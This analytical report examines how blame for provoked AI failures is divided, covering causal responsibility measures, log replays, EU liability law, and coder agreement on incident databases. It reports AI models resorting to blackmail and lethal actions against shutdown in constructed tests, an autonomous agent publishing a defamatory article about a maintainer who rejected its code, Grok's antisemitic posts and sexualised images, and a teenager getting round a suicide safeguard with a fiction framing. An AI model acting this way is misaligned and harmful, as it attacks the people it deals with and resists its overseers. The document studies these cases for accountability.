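The investigator cannot calculate which standard to use. A shop choosing between products would compare its model with others it could buy. A regulator who thought the whole industry careless might compare the model with the safest one that anyone had shown to be possible. Whichever standard the investigator uses, she should publish the four failure rates with the shares, so that readers who prefer another standard can redo the calculation.

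### Many provokers and one safeguard

Failure rates are less helpful when a crowd provokes a system and no one person's contribution was necessary. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a measure for such cases called the degree of responsibility. The investigator finds the smallest number, k, of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on a given factor. That factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or zero if it isn't a cause.

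They illustrate it with an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result were 6–5, each of the six winning votes would be decisive, and each of those six voters would have a degree of 1.

Suppose ten visitors to the furniture shop's channel each send a message that would have produced the insult on its own. One visitor's message would make a difference only if the other nine stayed away, so each visitor has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. With n such visitors, each has 1/n. If a single safeguard, such as giving each visitor a private chat, would have stopped all ten messages, the shop's failure to use it has a degree of responsibility of 1, because using it would have prevented the insult with no other change.

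In the earlier example, 500 people reported a post and 100 reports were enough to remove it. Any one person's report would become decisive only if 400 others withdrew theirs, so each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/401. If a human check would have saved the post, the platform's decision not to use one has a degree of 1.

These degrees don't add up to one. They also don't measure guilt, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to each person, so a degree ten times higher than each provoker's doesn't make the shop ten times as guilty. A troll can lower his own degree by recruiting more trolls. The investigator can counter this by also treating the group as a single cause, which gives the group a degree of 1.

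The order of events can change the answer. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would otherwise have broken the bottle, but his degree is 0 because his rock never hit it. Suzy's degree is 1 or 1/2, depending on which imaginary changes the investigator allows. Similarly, if a log showed that the chatbot was answering one visitor when it produced the insult, that visitor could be a cause while the other nine were not.

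Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody in the squad knows which, the marksman who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the shop believed there was a 5% chance that its chatbot was weak enough for a shared conversation to end in an insult. The shop's degree of blame would then be 0.05. A critic could argue that two earlier insults should have raised that belief to 90%, which would make the degree of blame 0.9. The calculation shows that they disagree about what the shop should have known, but it can't settle who is right.

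There is some evidence that people reason in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility within groups. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did. The measure therefore describes ordinary judgement reasonably well, but ordinary judgement may not be the best guide to what a shop should repair.

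### Blackmail in constructed scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models in scenarios where they faced being shut down. According to Shambaugh's summary in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the models threatened to expose extramarital affairs, leaked confidential information and took lethal actions within the scenarios. He adds that Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

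Summerfield and colleagues objected to a blackmail test of this kind, in effect attributing much of the blackmail to the provocation. Researchers can test that claim because they wrote the scenario and can change one part at a time. They could remove the threat of shutdown, give the model an honest way to object, or put another model in the same position.

Suppose one model resorts to blackmail in 80 of 100 runs and another in 20, and neither does so when it has an honest way to object. Closing off that option has a probability of necessity of 1 for both models, so the critics would be right that the researchers' design was essential. But the pressure was the same for both models, so it can't explain why one resorted to blackmail four times as often. Using the first model instead of the second has a probability of necessity of 0.75.

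Researchers build tests of rare behaviour to produce behaviour that hardly ever occurs otherwise, so the provocation will have a probability of necessity close to 1 in almost any well-designed test. "The researchers made it do that" is therefore a weak defence of a particular model. Comparing models under the same pressure is more informative.

A high rate of blackmail in a constructed scenario still reveals little about the danger in ordinary use, because the situation may be rare. If it arose in one deployment in a million, a model that resorted to blackmail 80% of the time would do so less than once per million deployments on average. Critics who call such scenarios unrealistic have a stronger case when they dispute the size of the risk than when they dispute whether the model has a weakness.

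### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

A few months later, the same question came up in a real case, where no researcher controlled the setting. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project required a human in the loop for new code and he had set the task aside for beginners. The agent then published an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It had researched his past work for the article, and it also invented details.

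On 12 February, Willison (2026) described the agent as autonomous enough to have answered the rejection with a link to its own article. It was harder to establish whether anyone had told it to do so. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an agent working on their computers with little supervision, and at first nobody knew whose it was.

The person running the agent came forward anonymously mid-month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. The operator also claimed that most of their messages to the agent were only a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which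 is presumably missing a "not".

The operator also published the agent's instruction file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh found no sign of a conventional jailbreak in the file. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

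Shambaugh weighed three explanations and gave his own odds:

| Explanation | Odds | Who provoked the failure | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked him without instructions to do so | 75% | Nobody | All the operator's messages up to publication |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator | The same messages |
| A person wrote the article or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | That person | The agent's activity log and the model providers' records |

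The best public evidence is the agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Shambaugh found that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article 8 hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the article, since the operator could have sent a message at any point. The operator also had reason to play down any involvement, and Shambaugh, as the article's target, is not a neutral judge.

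Under the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely, his rejection of the code set off the attack, but he wasn't trying to cause one, so this wasn't a deliberately provoked failure. Under the second explanation, the deployer deliberately provoked it. In an incident database with one field for intent, the incident would therefore have to be labeled "Intentional" or "Unintentional" depending on a message that the public has never seen.

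The operator's decision to run the agent is a cause under either of the first two explanations. The dispute is mainly about what the operator intended and should have foreseen, and replays could help with foreseeability. Suppose an investigator reran the episode 1,000 times with the published instruction file and got 20 attacks, then 1,000 times with OpenClaw's default file and got 1. The probability of necessity for the changes to the file would be 0.95, so the attack probably would not have happened without them.

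Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding a cause would produce the outcome where it would otherwise not have occurred. Under the same assumptions and invented figures, this probability would be about 0.02. The operator could fairly argue that the file was unlikely to cause an attack on any one occasion. But an agent whose code is rejected 50 times has many chances to attack, so even a 2% risk per rejection would be worth guarding against.

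### Which logs would settle such cases

For the attack on Shambaugh, the most useful record would be the operator's timestamped messages. A complete set would show whether anyone had ordered or approved the article. The next most useful would be the edit history of the instruction file, which Shambaugh asked for before the operator came forward. It would show whether a person or the agent had added the combative lines.

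To replay the event, an investigator would also need to know which model decided to write the article and the exact text it was reading at the time, including search results and tool outputs. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so, as Shambaugh points out, no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Ezell and colleagues also recommend that incident reports give the model's exact version and settings, including random seeds. In serious cases, they think investigators should get access to the same version in the same software environment.

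A replay also needs a safe copy of the outside world. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, because a rerun with real ones could issue a second refund or publish a second attack. Replaying this case on the live internet would also be flawed because the agent could now find dozens of articles about what it did last time.

#### Privacy

The logs needed to settle such cases contain other people's information. In the furniture shop, they would include the woman's order and perhaps her address, and she did not agree to a replay or an investigation. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping fuller ones for investigators who ask. Redacted logs are fine for reading, but redaction can change the result of a replay, because models are sensitive to wording and may respond differently to a blank than to a name. Replacing her details with realistic false ones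 would probably distort the result less, though the investigator would have to check that.

Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply, and that the memory systems of current agents may not keep good enough records for investigators. Where companies have agreed not to store a customer's data, investigators may have no record of the interaction to replay.

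#### Random variation

Even with complete logs, an investigator can't get most models to repeat their output exactly. Shah explains that a model on a company's shared servers can give different answers to the same input, even at its least random setting, because small rounding differences depend on how many requests the servers are handling together. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did give identical answers. For a hosted chatbot, an investigator can usually estimate how often a failure recurs but can't reproduce the original conversation word for word.

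She also has to check that the replay starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored copies that looked identical. The copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the original.

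This experiment shows that an investigator should compare her replays with the original event as well as with each other. Because it involved no language model and the final results never changed, it doesn't show that such errors distort attributions.

Measuring rare failures takes many replays. The investigator would need roughly 23,000 ordinary conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level. A few dozen provoked conversations with each would be enough to tell 40% from 5%. But the Shapley split hardly depends on the small rates. If neither model ever failed in ordinary conversations, the provocation's share would still be 56%.

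More replays would make all these rates more precise, but the rates would still describe conversations in general. If the reference model would have produced 50 of the 400 insults anyway, no number of replays can show whether those 50 include the insult to the woman whose sofa was late.

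## How companies, courts and regulators divide responsibility

A failure rate alone is not enough to win compensation for a provoked failure, because a court also has to decide which of the many causes count in law. Every company involved can offer the obvious defence that somebody else provoked the failure on purpose.

### When a deliberate act breaks the chain of causation

Before holding a defendant liable, courts consider whether the harm would have happened without him and also apply a test of legal causation. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a Hong Kong guide for the public, describes this second test as an evaluative judgment, often guided by common sense and policy. A defendant may escape liability if a new, independent event, called an intervening act, breaks the chain of causation between his wrongdoing and the damage.

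The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of when people stop tracing causes back. According to Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, their two main principles are abnormality and choice. People tend to pick out as causes unusual things and things that somebody chose to do. They don't blame a fire on oxygen, although it needs oxygen to burn, because oxygen is always there. If a gardener leaves dry leaves by a fence and a vandal sets them alight, most people trace the fire back to the vandal and stop. Summers finds good support for both principles in experimental psychology, so this stop rule is at least widely shared.

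English criminal law has a strict version of the rule, as tutor2u's *R v Pagett (1983)* explains. A third party breaks the chain of causation only if their act is free, deliberate and informed, and so independent of the accused that the law should treat it as the sole cause of death. Pagett held a girl in front of him while he shot at police officers, who fired back and killed her. The officers were reacting to his shots, so they did not act freely in the required sense, and he remained responsible.

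An important exception covers defendants whose duty was to guard against the deliberate act. Suppose a furniture shop hires a watchman for its warehouse, and he sleeps while a thief steals the sofas. The thief acted freely and knowingly, but the watchman can't use that as an excuse, because his job was to stop thieves.

The man who coaxed the shop's chatbot acted freely and deliberately, but he may not have been fully informed if he never noticed that other customers were in the channel. Even if he had noticed, the shop and the software company would have to show that protecting customers from people like him wasn't their job. The abnormality principle doesn't help them much either, because people have tried to make public chatbots misbehave since the first ones appeared.

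### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

Legislation can create a duty to guard against people who provoke AI failures. The EU's AI Act does so through the idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as use that conflicts with the system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose is the one described by the provider, the Act's term for a developer. The "other systems" include AI systems, so the definition could cover an agent that picks up hostile instructions from another agent.

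A developer that forbids jailbreaks makes it easier to prove both that jailbreaking is contrary to the system's intended purpose and that the developer expected people to try it. For example, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, on the website of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, prohibits "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection".

Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art, subject to proportionality. A provider therefore doesn't have to prevent every misuse at any cost.

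The definition leaves out how specific the foresight must be. Any developer can foresee that somebody will try to jailbreak its model, but few could have predicted that a particular poem would work. Nearly all jailbreaks are foreseeable if the general expectation is enough, but hardly any new ones are if the developer must have been able to predict the particular method. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the core concepts that remain unclear.

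The Act also defines "deployer" more narrowly than the current guide for the AI Incident Database does. The Act excludes anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity, so the man in the furniture shop's channel could be a deployer in the database but not under EU law.

### The EU's new product liability directive

The AI Act sets out what companies must do in advance, while a separate directive on product liability determines who compensates people after harm occurs. According to Wikipedia's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The text published by the Council of the European Union counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

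Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A customer who was only upset by an insult could not claim, and neither could the Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a car for a dollar.

#### Third parties and injured people

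Under Article 13, a company's liability to the injured person stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. A court may reduce or remove that liability if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage along with the defect.

Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot, after an hour of coaxing, assures a customer that a glass coffee table will bear her weight. She stands on it to change a light bulb, the glass breaks, and her injuries come to €20,000. If the chatbot was defective and the defect helped to cause the injury, the result depends on who did the coaxing:

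| Who coaxed the chatbot | What the company owes the customer |
|---|---|
| Nobody | €20,000 |
| A stranger in the shared channel | €20,000 |
| The customer herself, as a joke, before she relied on the answer | Anything from nothing to €20,000, depending on her fault |
| Somebody for whom she is legally responsible, such as her young son | Anything from nothing to €20,000, depending on his fault |

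The company that pays the customer can try to recover the money from the stranger if national law allows it. But the company bears the risk that he has no money or can't be found, a risk the customer would bear if the law treated his act as breaking the chain of causation. The directive's preamble gives consumer protection as the reason, and its example of a third party is someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

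The shop and the software company could both be liable. A business that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name on the product is treated as the manufacturer, and the supplier of a defective component is also liable. The customer could then claim the whole sum from either. However, a component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the product that contains its component, so the software company could argue that the real defect was the shared conversation.

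#### What counts as a defect

Since a third party's act doesn't reduce liability, companies have more reason to deny that the product was defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use.

The directive's preamble limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", while the AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't mention lawfulness. A fraudster's jailbreak might therefore be foreseeable under the Act but fall outside foreseeable use under the directive. An injured person could still argue that the weakness was itself a defect, because the preamble says a vulnerability can make a product less safe than the public may expect. Courts will have to decide whether susceptibility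 to jailbreaks is that kind of vulnerability.

Replays like those described earlier would help the customer, but she couldn't win solely by showing that another model resisted the same messages. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so she would also have to connect the comparison to what people can reasonably expect.

The directive also provides a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This defence would rarely succeed in jailbreak cases, because the general weakness is well known even where nobody can fully fix it. The lack of a full fix is more relevant to how much safety people are entitled to expect.

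An injured person can get evidence that incident editors never see. Once she presents a plausible case, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that either is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can't use its terms of service to escape liability to her, so a clause forbidding jailbreaks would not defeat her claim.

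### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the next few days, xAI attributed this first to its users and then to its own instructions to Grok.

Grok's posts appeared on 8 July. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) writes that they followed inflammatory comments by a troll account with a Jewish surname. One user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. The question looks like bait, but it barely counts as a jailbreak because the user didn't invent a story or disguise the request.

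The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). This explanation emphasized the users' role but conceded that the model was weak. He later blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. In this version, the users' success depended on the company's own change to Grok's standing instructions.

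On 12 July, a statement from Grok's account was more specific. An update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The staff had run "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they identified:

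- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

According to the statement, these lines led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread. Users and instructions were therefore both causes. But the users' behavior on 8 July was normal for X, while the instructions had just changed. By the abnormality principle, the change is the better candidate for the main cause.

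Some evidence against the manipulation story was public before xAI dropped it. Czopek reports that over the weekend of 4 July the company changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok had also produced extremist material without provocation two months earlier, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed that episode on an unauthorised change to the instructions and promised new checks on such changes. A botched update in July suggests that those checks were inadequate.

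The statement of 12 July is much better evidence than Musk's first remark because it rests on experiments. But the company ran those experiments itself, and the passage Willison quotes doesn't give failure rates with and without the three lines, or explain why the line added over the holiday weekend isn't among them. By the company's own account, the decisive change was in its instructions, so a record that still attributed the posts to manipulation by users would be out of date.

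### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children, by typing simple requests. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok generated at at least 23,000.

X held users responsible for illegal content they made with Grok. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that, after nearly a week of criticism, X threatened those users with suspension and legal action but didn't apologise for what Grok could do. When a user compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing, Musk replied that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns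 Users*.

The comparison to a pen is right about intent, because the users wanted the images and Grok had no purpose of its own in making them. But it misses how much control the company behind Grok had. The company received every request and could have filtered it, while a pen's manufacturer can't see what anyone is writing or make the pen refuse. Unlike a pen, Grok can also supply a skill that its user lacks.

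The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the person had not consented. Users did not have to trick Grok, and there was hardly any safeguard to attack, so in Hoffmann's terms this looks more like plain misuse than an attack.

Vergnolle describes weak preparation. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk.

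#### What the regulators are asking

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. The case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), lists the duties at issue, which include assessing the risk of illegal content and protecting users from it. X could breach these duties even if users had caused every image, so Ofcom can decide whether X complied without deciding whether the user or Grok was the main cause.

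Ofcom is investigating X, the platform that offered the image generator, but not xAI, which developed it. In February, Ofcom found that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* (2026). The difference reflects the reach of British law rather than how much each company contributed, so an editor who used official investigations to fill in a database's entity field could easily be misled.

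The British case was still open at Ofcom's latest update, on 14 October 2026. X had changed its age checks after Ofcom found that some unverified users could reach pornography, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of the inquiry to illegal content and complaints. The regulator is now deciding whether X broke the law. In early December the European Commission had not reached a decision in its own investigation either. The EU's new ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts another law will help much if regulators don't enforce the ones they have.

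### When the user is the one who gets hurt

A company has a stronger argument when the person who bypassed its safeguards is also the victim. It can say that the victim broke its terms, ignored its warnings and worked hard to obtain the harmful answer. Under the EU directive, provocation can reduce what the company owes only if it came from the victim.

The question could arise in a growing number of American cases, under the courts' own rules. In June 2026 a mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design had led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints.

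A user who gets round a safeguard isn't always at fault. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss methods of suicide with a distressed teenager, then answers when he says the question is for a story. He evaded the rule deliberately, so on a literal reading he provoked the failure. But the rule existed to protect people in his condition, much as a hospital watches a suicidal patient because he may try to harm himself. A hospital that stopped watching could hardly defend itself by saying the patient had acted deliberately.

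The company's best reply would be that it can't watch every user as closely as a hospital watches one patient. Millions of people write fiction, and a model that treated them all as suicidal would be insulting and not very useful. The strength of this reply depends on the rest of the conversation. If the teenager had described his own despair for weeks, his calling the request a "story" should have carried little weight.

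Another recent complaint shows how compensation for harm from the same chatbot conversation could depend on who sues. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If the EU's rule applied and a defective product had contributed to an injury to the husband, the woman's part in it would not reduce his compensation, but it could reduce hers if she claimed for an injury of her own.

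### When the provocation is a search for evidence

A company may also accuse a claimant of provoking the failure it is suing over. Suppose a newspaper suspects that a developer copied its articles to train a chatbot. Its staff spend a week writing prompts until the chatbot reproduces several articles almost word for word. The newspaper sues, and the developer replies that the staff broke its terms of use and that no ordinary reader would have seen the copies.

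The reply is relevant to only part of the case, because provocation can explain why the chatbot produced the text but not where it got the text. Prompts can make a chatbot rude in ways its developer never intended, but they can't make it reproduce 600 words it has never had access to. The developer's training data must have contained the missing text unless the staff typed it in or the chatbot looked it up online.

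The harm to the newspaper depends partly on how easily the chatbot reproduces its articles. If copies appear only after hundreds of attempts, few readers will use the chatbot to avoid paying for a subscription. An expert could measure this by asking the chatbot ordinary questions about the news and counting how often it reproduces an article. The expert should also check how much of each article the newspaper's staff included in their prompts. A prompt containing the first half of an article is weaker evidence than one containing only the headline, although a chatbot that correctly completes the second half has still been exposed to it.

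Although the staff tried to make the system misbehave, as an attacker would, their purpose was to document something the developer may already have done, so such a search should not be called an attack.

### How seldom companies explain themselves

Most incidents never reach a court or a regulator. Richards and colleagues examined the 4,743 reports attached to their 962 incidents to see what companies say voluntarily. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors had labelled certain reports as responses, meaning official statements from an organisation allegedly responsible for the AI system.

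The editors had labelled 163 reports covering 48 incidents, but 97% of them didn't meet the definition. Some contained only a comment that a journalist or regulator had asked for, and others came from victims, legislators or other people who were not responsible. The remaining five included Microsoft's account of its chatbot Tay. Richards and colleagues found that companies issued these official responses when there was little they could deny. The companies said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learned. xAI's list of faulty instructions seems unusually candid by comparison.

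One might expect more accountability where everybody knows who is responsible. Richards and colleagues found no such link:

| Who was responsible for the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a labelled response |
|---|---|---|
| One known organisation was both developer and deployer | 45% | 33% |
| Both developer and deployer were unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

These shares imply that about 4% of incidents in the first row had a labelled response, compared with about 15% in the second. Four-fifths of the incidents with unknown parties involved deepfakes, and the responses came from parents, schools, police and lawmakers. For example, the circulation of fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school drew 21 labelled responses, although nobody had publicly identified who made the images.

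These figures are better evidence about public pressure than about accountability in a stricter sense, because they count a demand for a new law as a response even though it doesn't compensate anyone. The sample is also small and comes mainly from English-language news. Still, the figures undermine the assumption that filling in the developer and deployer fields will by itself make companies answer for a failure.

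Whether the victim is an organisation or an individual may matter more. Richards and colleagues offer tentative evidence that organisations get better responses. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation, whereas users harmed by big technology companies mostly got brief acknowledgements or a temporarily disabled feature. The researchers found no responses for language models that other businesses had deployed, as in the furniture shop's case.

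### Whether makers should pay for provoked failures

Supporters of liability argue that a company has little reason to build safeguards if it can always blame the person who provoked the failure. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold the makers accountable for the harm their systems do. Opponents reply that almost any capable system can be misused, so making developers pay for every misuse would penalize them for building useful systems. A developer might respond by making its system refuse honest requests or by withdrawing it.

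Both arguments can be right about the same product. Suppose a chatbot earns its developer €300,000 a year and is worth another €2 million to its users. Provokers use it to do €600,000 of harm to other people, and hardly any of the provokers can be traced. A filter that costs €100,000 a year would prevent €250,000 of that harm.

| Who pays for the harm | What the developer would do | Uncompensated harm per year |
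|---|---|---|
| Only the provokers | Keep the product and leave out the filter | €600,000 |
| The developer, always | Withdraw the product, since even with the filter it would lose €150,000 a year | None, but users lose €2 million of benefit |
| The developer, if it left out a reasonable safeguard | Add the filter and keep the product | €350,000 |

With these figures, the developer both adds the filter and keeps the product only under the last rule. That rule still leaves victims with €350,000 of losses, and it works only if a court can tell which safeguards were reasonable. If the chatbot earned €500,000 instead, the developer could pay for everything and stay in business, and making it do so would be fairer to the victims.

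The EU's product liability directive falls between the last two rules. An injured person needn't prove that the company was careless, but must show that its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. This protects a company with a useful model from being liable for every crime somebody commits with it. Much will depend on whether judges base the expected level of safety on what ordinary users want or on what developers can currently achieve.

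Liability for large developers also has limited effect because provokers can go elsewhere. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked about one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. It found that most of the harm was on small sites, often based abroad, while the strongest EU duties apply only to the largest platforms. A strict rule for well-known chatbots could push some of the abuse towards sites with no safeguards and no assets worth suing for.

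Shultz and colleagues propose extending responsibility to the businesses those sites depend on, such as app stores, payment providers and web hosts. They favour a "failure to prevent" liability modelled on British law, under which an organisation can be held liable for someone else's wrongdoing unless it took proper precautions. A payment company doesn't make the images and may not know about them, so it isn't the main cause. But it can cut off a site's income, and a legal duty would give it a reason to do so.

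## How far coders agree, and which biases they share

The labels in an incident database may come from only one coder, or one language model, working from a few news stories, whereas a court hears both sides before it decides who caused a harm. One way to check the labels is to give the same stories to a second coder and see whether the two sets match.

### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement is the share of incidents that two coders label identically. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two coders who usually choose "AI" as the main cause will often match even if neither has read the stories.

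Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of what influences responses to cybersecurity incidents, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose two coders label two batches of 100 provoked failures, and their disagreements split evenly:

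| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose "AI" | 60 | 80 |
| Both chose "Human" | 20 | 0 |
| They disagreed | 20 | 20 |
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | −0.11 |

In the first batch, each coder chose "AI" in 70 of 100 cases. By chance, both would choose "AI" in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and "Human" in 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree in 58%. In the second batch, each chose "AI" 90 times, so they would agree by chance in 82% of cases. Exact agreement is the same in both batches, but in the second the coders never agreed that a person was the main cause.

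### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's incidents. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well such models classify them. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the models and only the reports in the database. They then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which the team compared with those from eight models.

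For scales with a natural order, the team used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two expert reviewers, who had the same documents and instructions, scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. By a common convention, the first score is "fair" agreement (0.21 to 0.40) and the second is "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60).

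The models did worst on the EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero. The team then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, suggest clarifications to the instructions. With these added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the two human reviewers on all five of the tracker's classifications. But the team had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. The team plans to hold back some incidents to check this.

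The baseline is also easier to beat than it seems, because the team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the consensus. Suppose the reviewers agreed on 70% of labels and settled every dispute by adopting one reviewer's choice. On average, each reviewer would then match the consensus 85% of the time. A model that matched the consensus 75% of the time would beat the 70% baseline but still do worse than the average reviewer. The 85% is inflated because the reviewers set the consensus themselves, so comparing each model with each reviewer's original labels would be fairer.

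### Why the causal score says little about provoked failures

Every model comfortably beat the human baseline on the causal taxonomy, but this is limited evidence that they code entity and intent well, and those fields are the hardest to fill in for provoked failures. The score pools the two with a third field, which records whether the problem arose before or after deployment, and it counts exact matches without correcting for chance.

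The AI Incident Database's totals for 988 incidents show how much this could matter. The last column gives the agreement between two imaginary coders who ignore the reports and pick labels at random, at the rates found in the database:

| Field | Most common value | Incidents with that value | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 (97%) | 94% |
| Entity | AI | 699 (71%) | 58% |
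| Intent | Unintentional | 560 (57%) | 50% |
| All three pooled | | | 67% |

The timing label is nearly always "post-deployment" because the database mostly records harm from systems already in use. A coder who labelled every entry "post-deployment, AI, unintentional" without reading it would match 75% of the database's labels.

A pooled score can therefore be high even when agreement on the difficult fields is poor. Suppose two coders agree on timing in all ten incidents, on entity in seven and on intent in six. Their pooled agreement is 23 out of 30, or 77%. At the chance rates in the table, however, kappa would be only about 0.28 for entity and 0.20 for intent. These chance rates are only a rough guide to the pilot, because its ten incidents had their own mix of values.

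The team also didn't choose the incidents to test provoked failures. It took one from each of MIT's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Only two came from the domain for malicious actors, and those may not have been provoked failures either, since the software in a deepfake scam can work as designed and do what the scammer wants. Ten incidents is also a very small sample. If two coders agreed on seven, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

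### Other agreement studies

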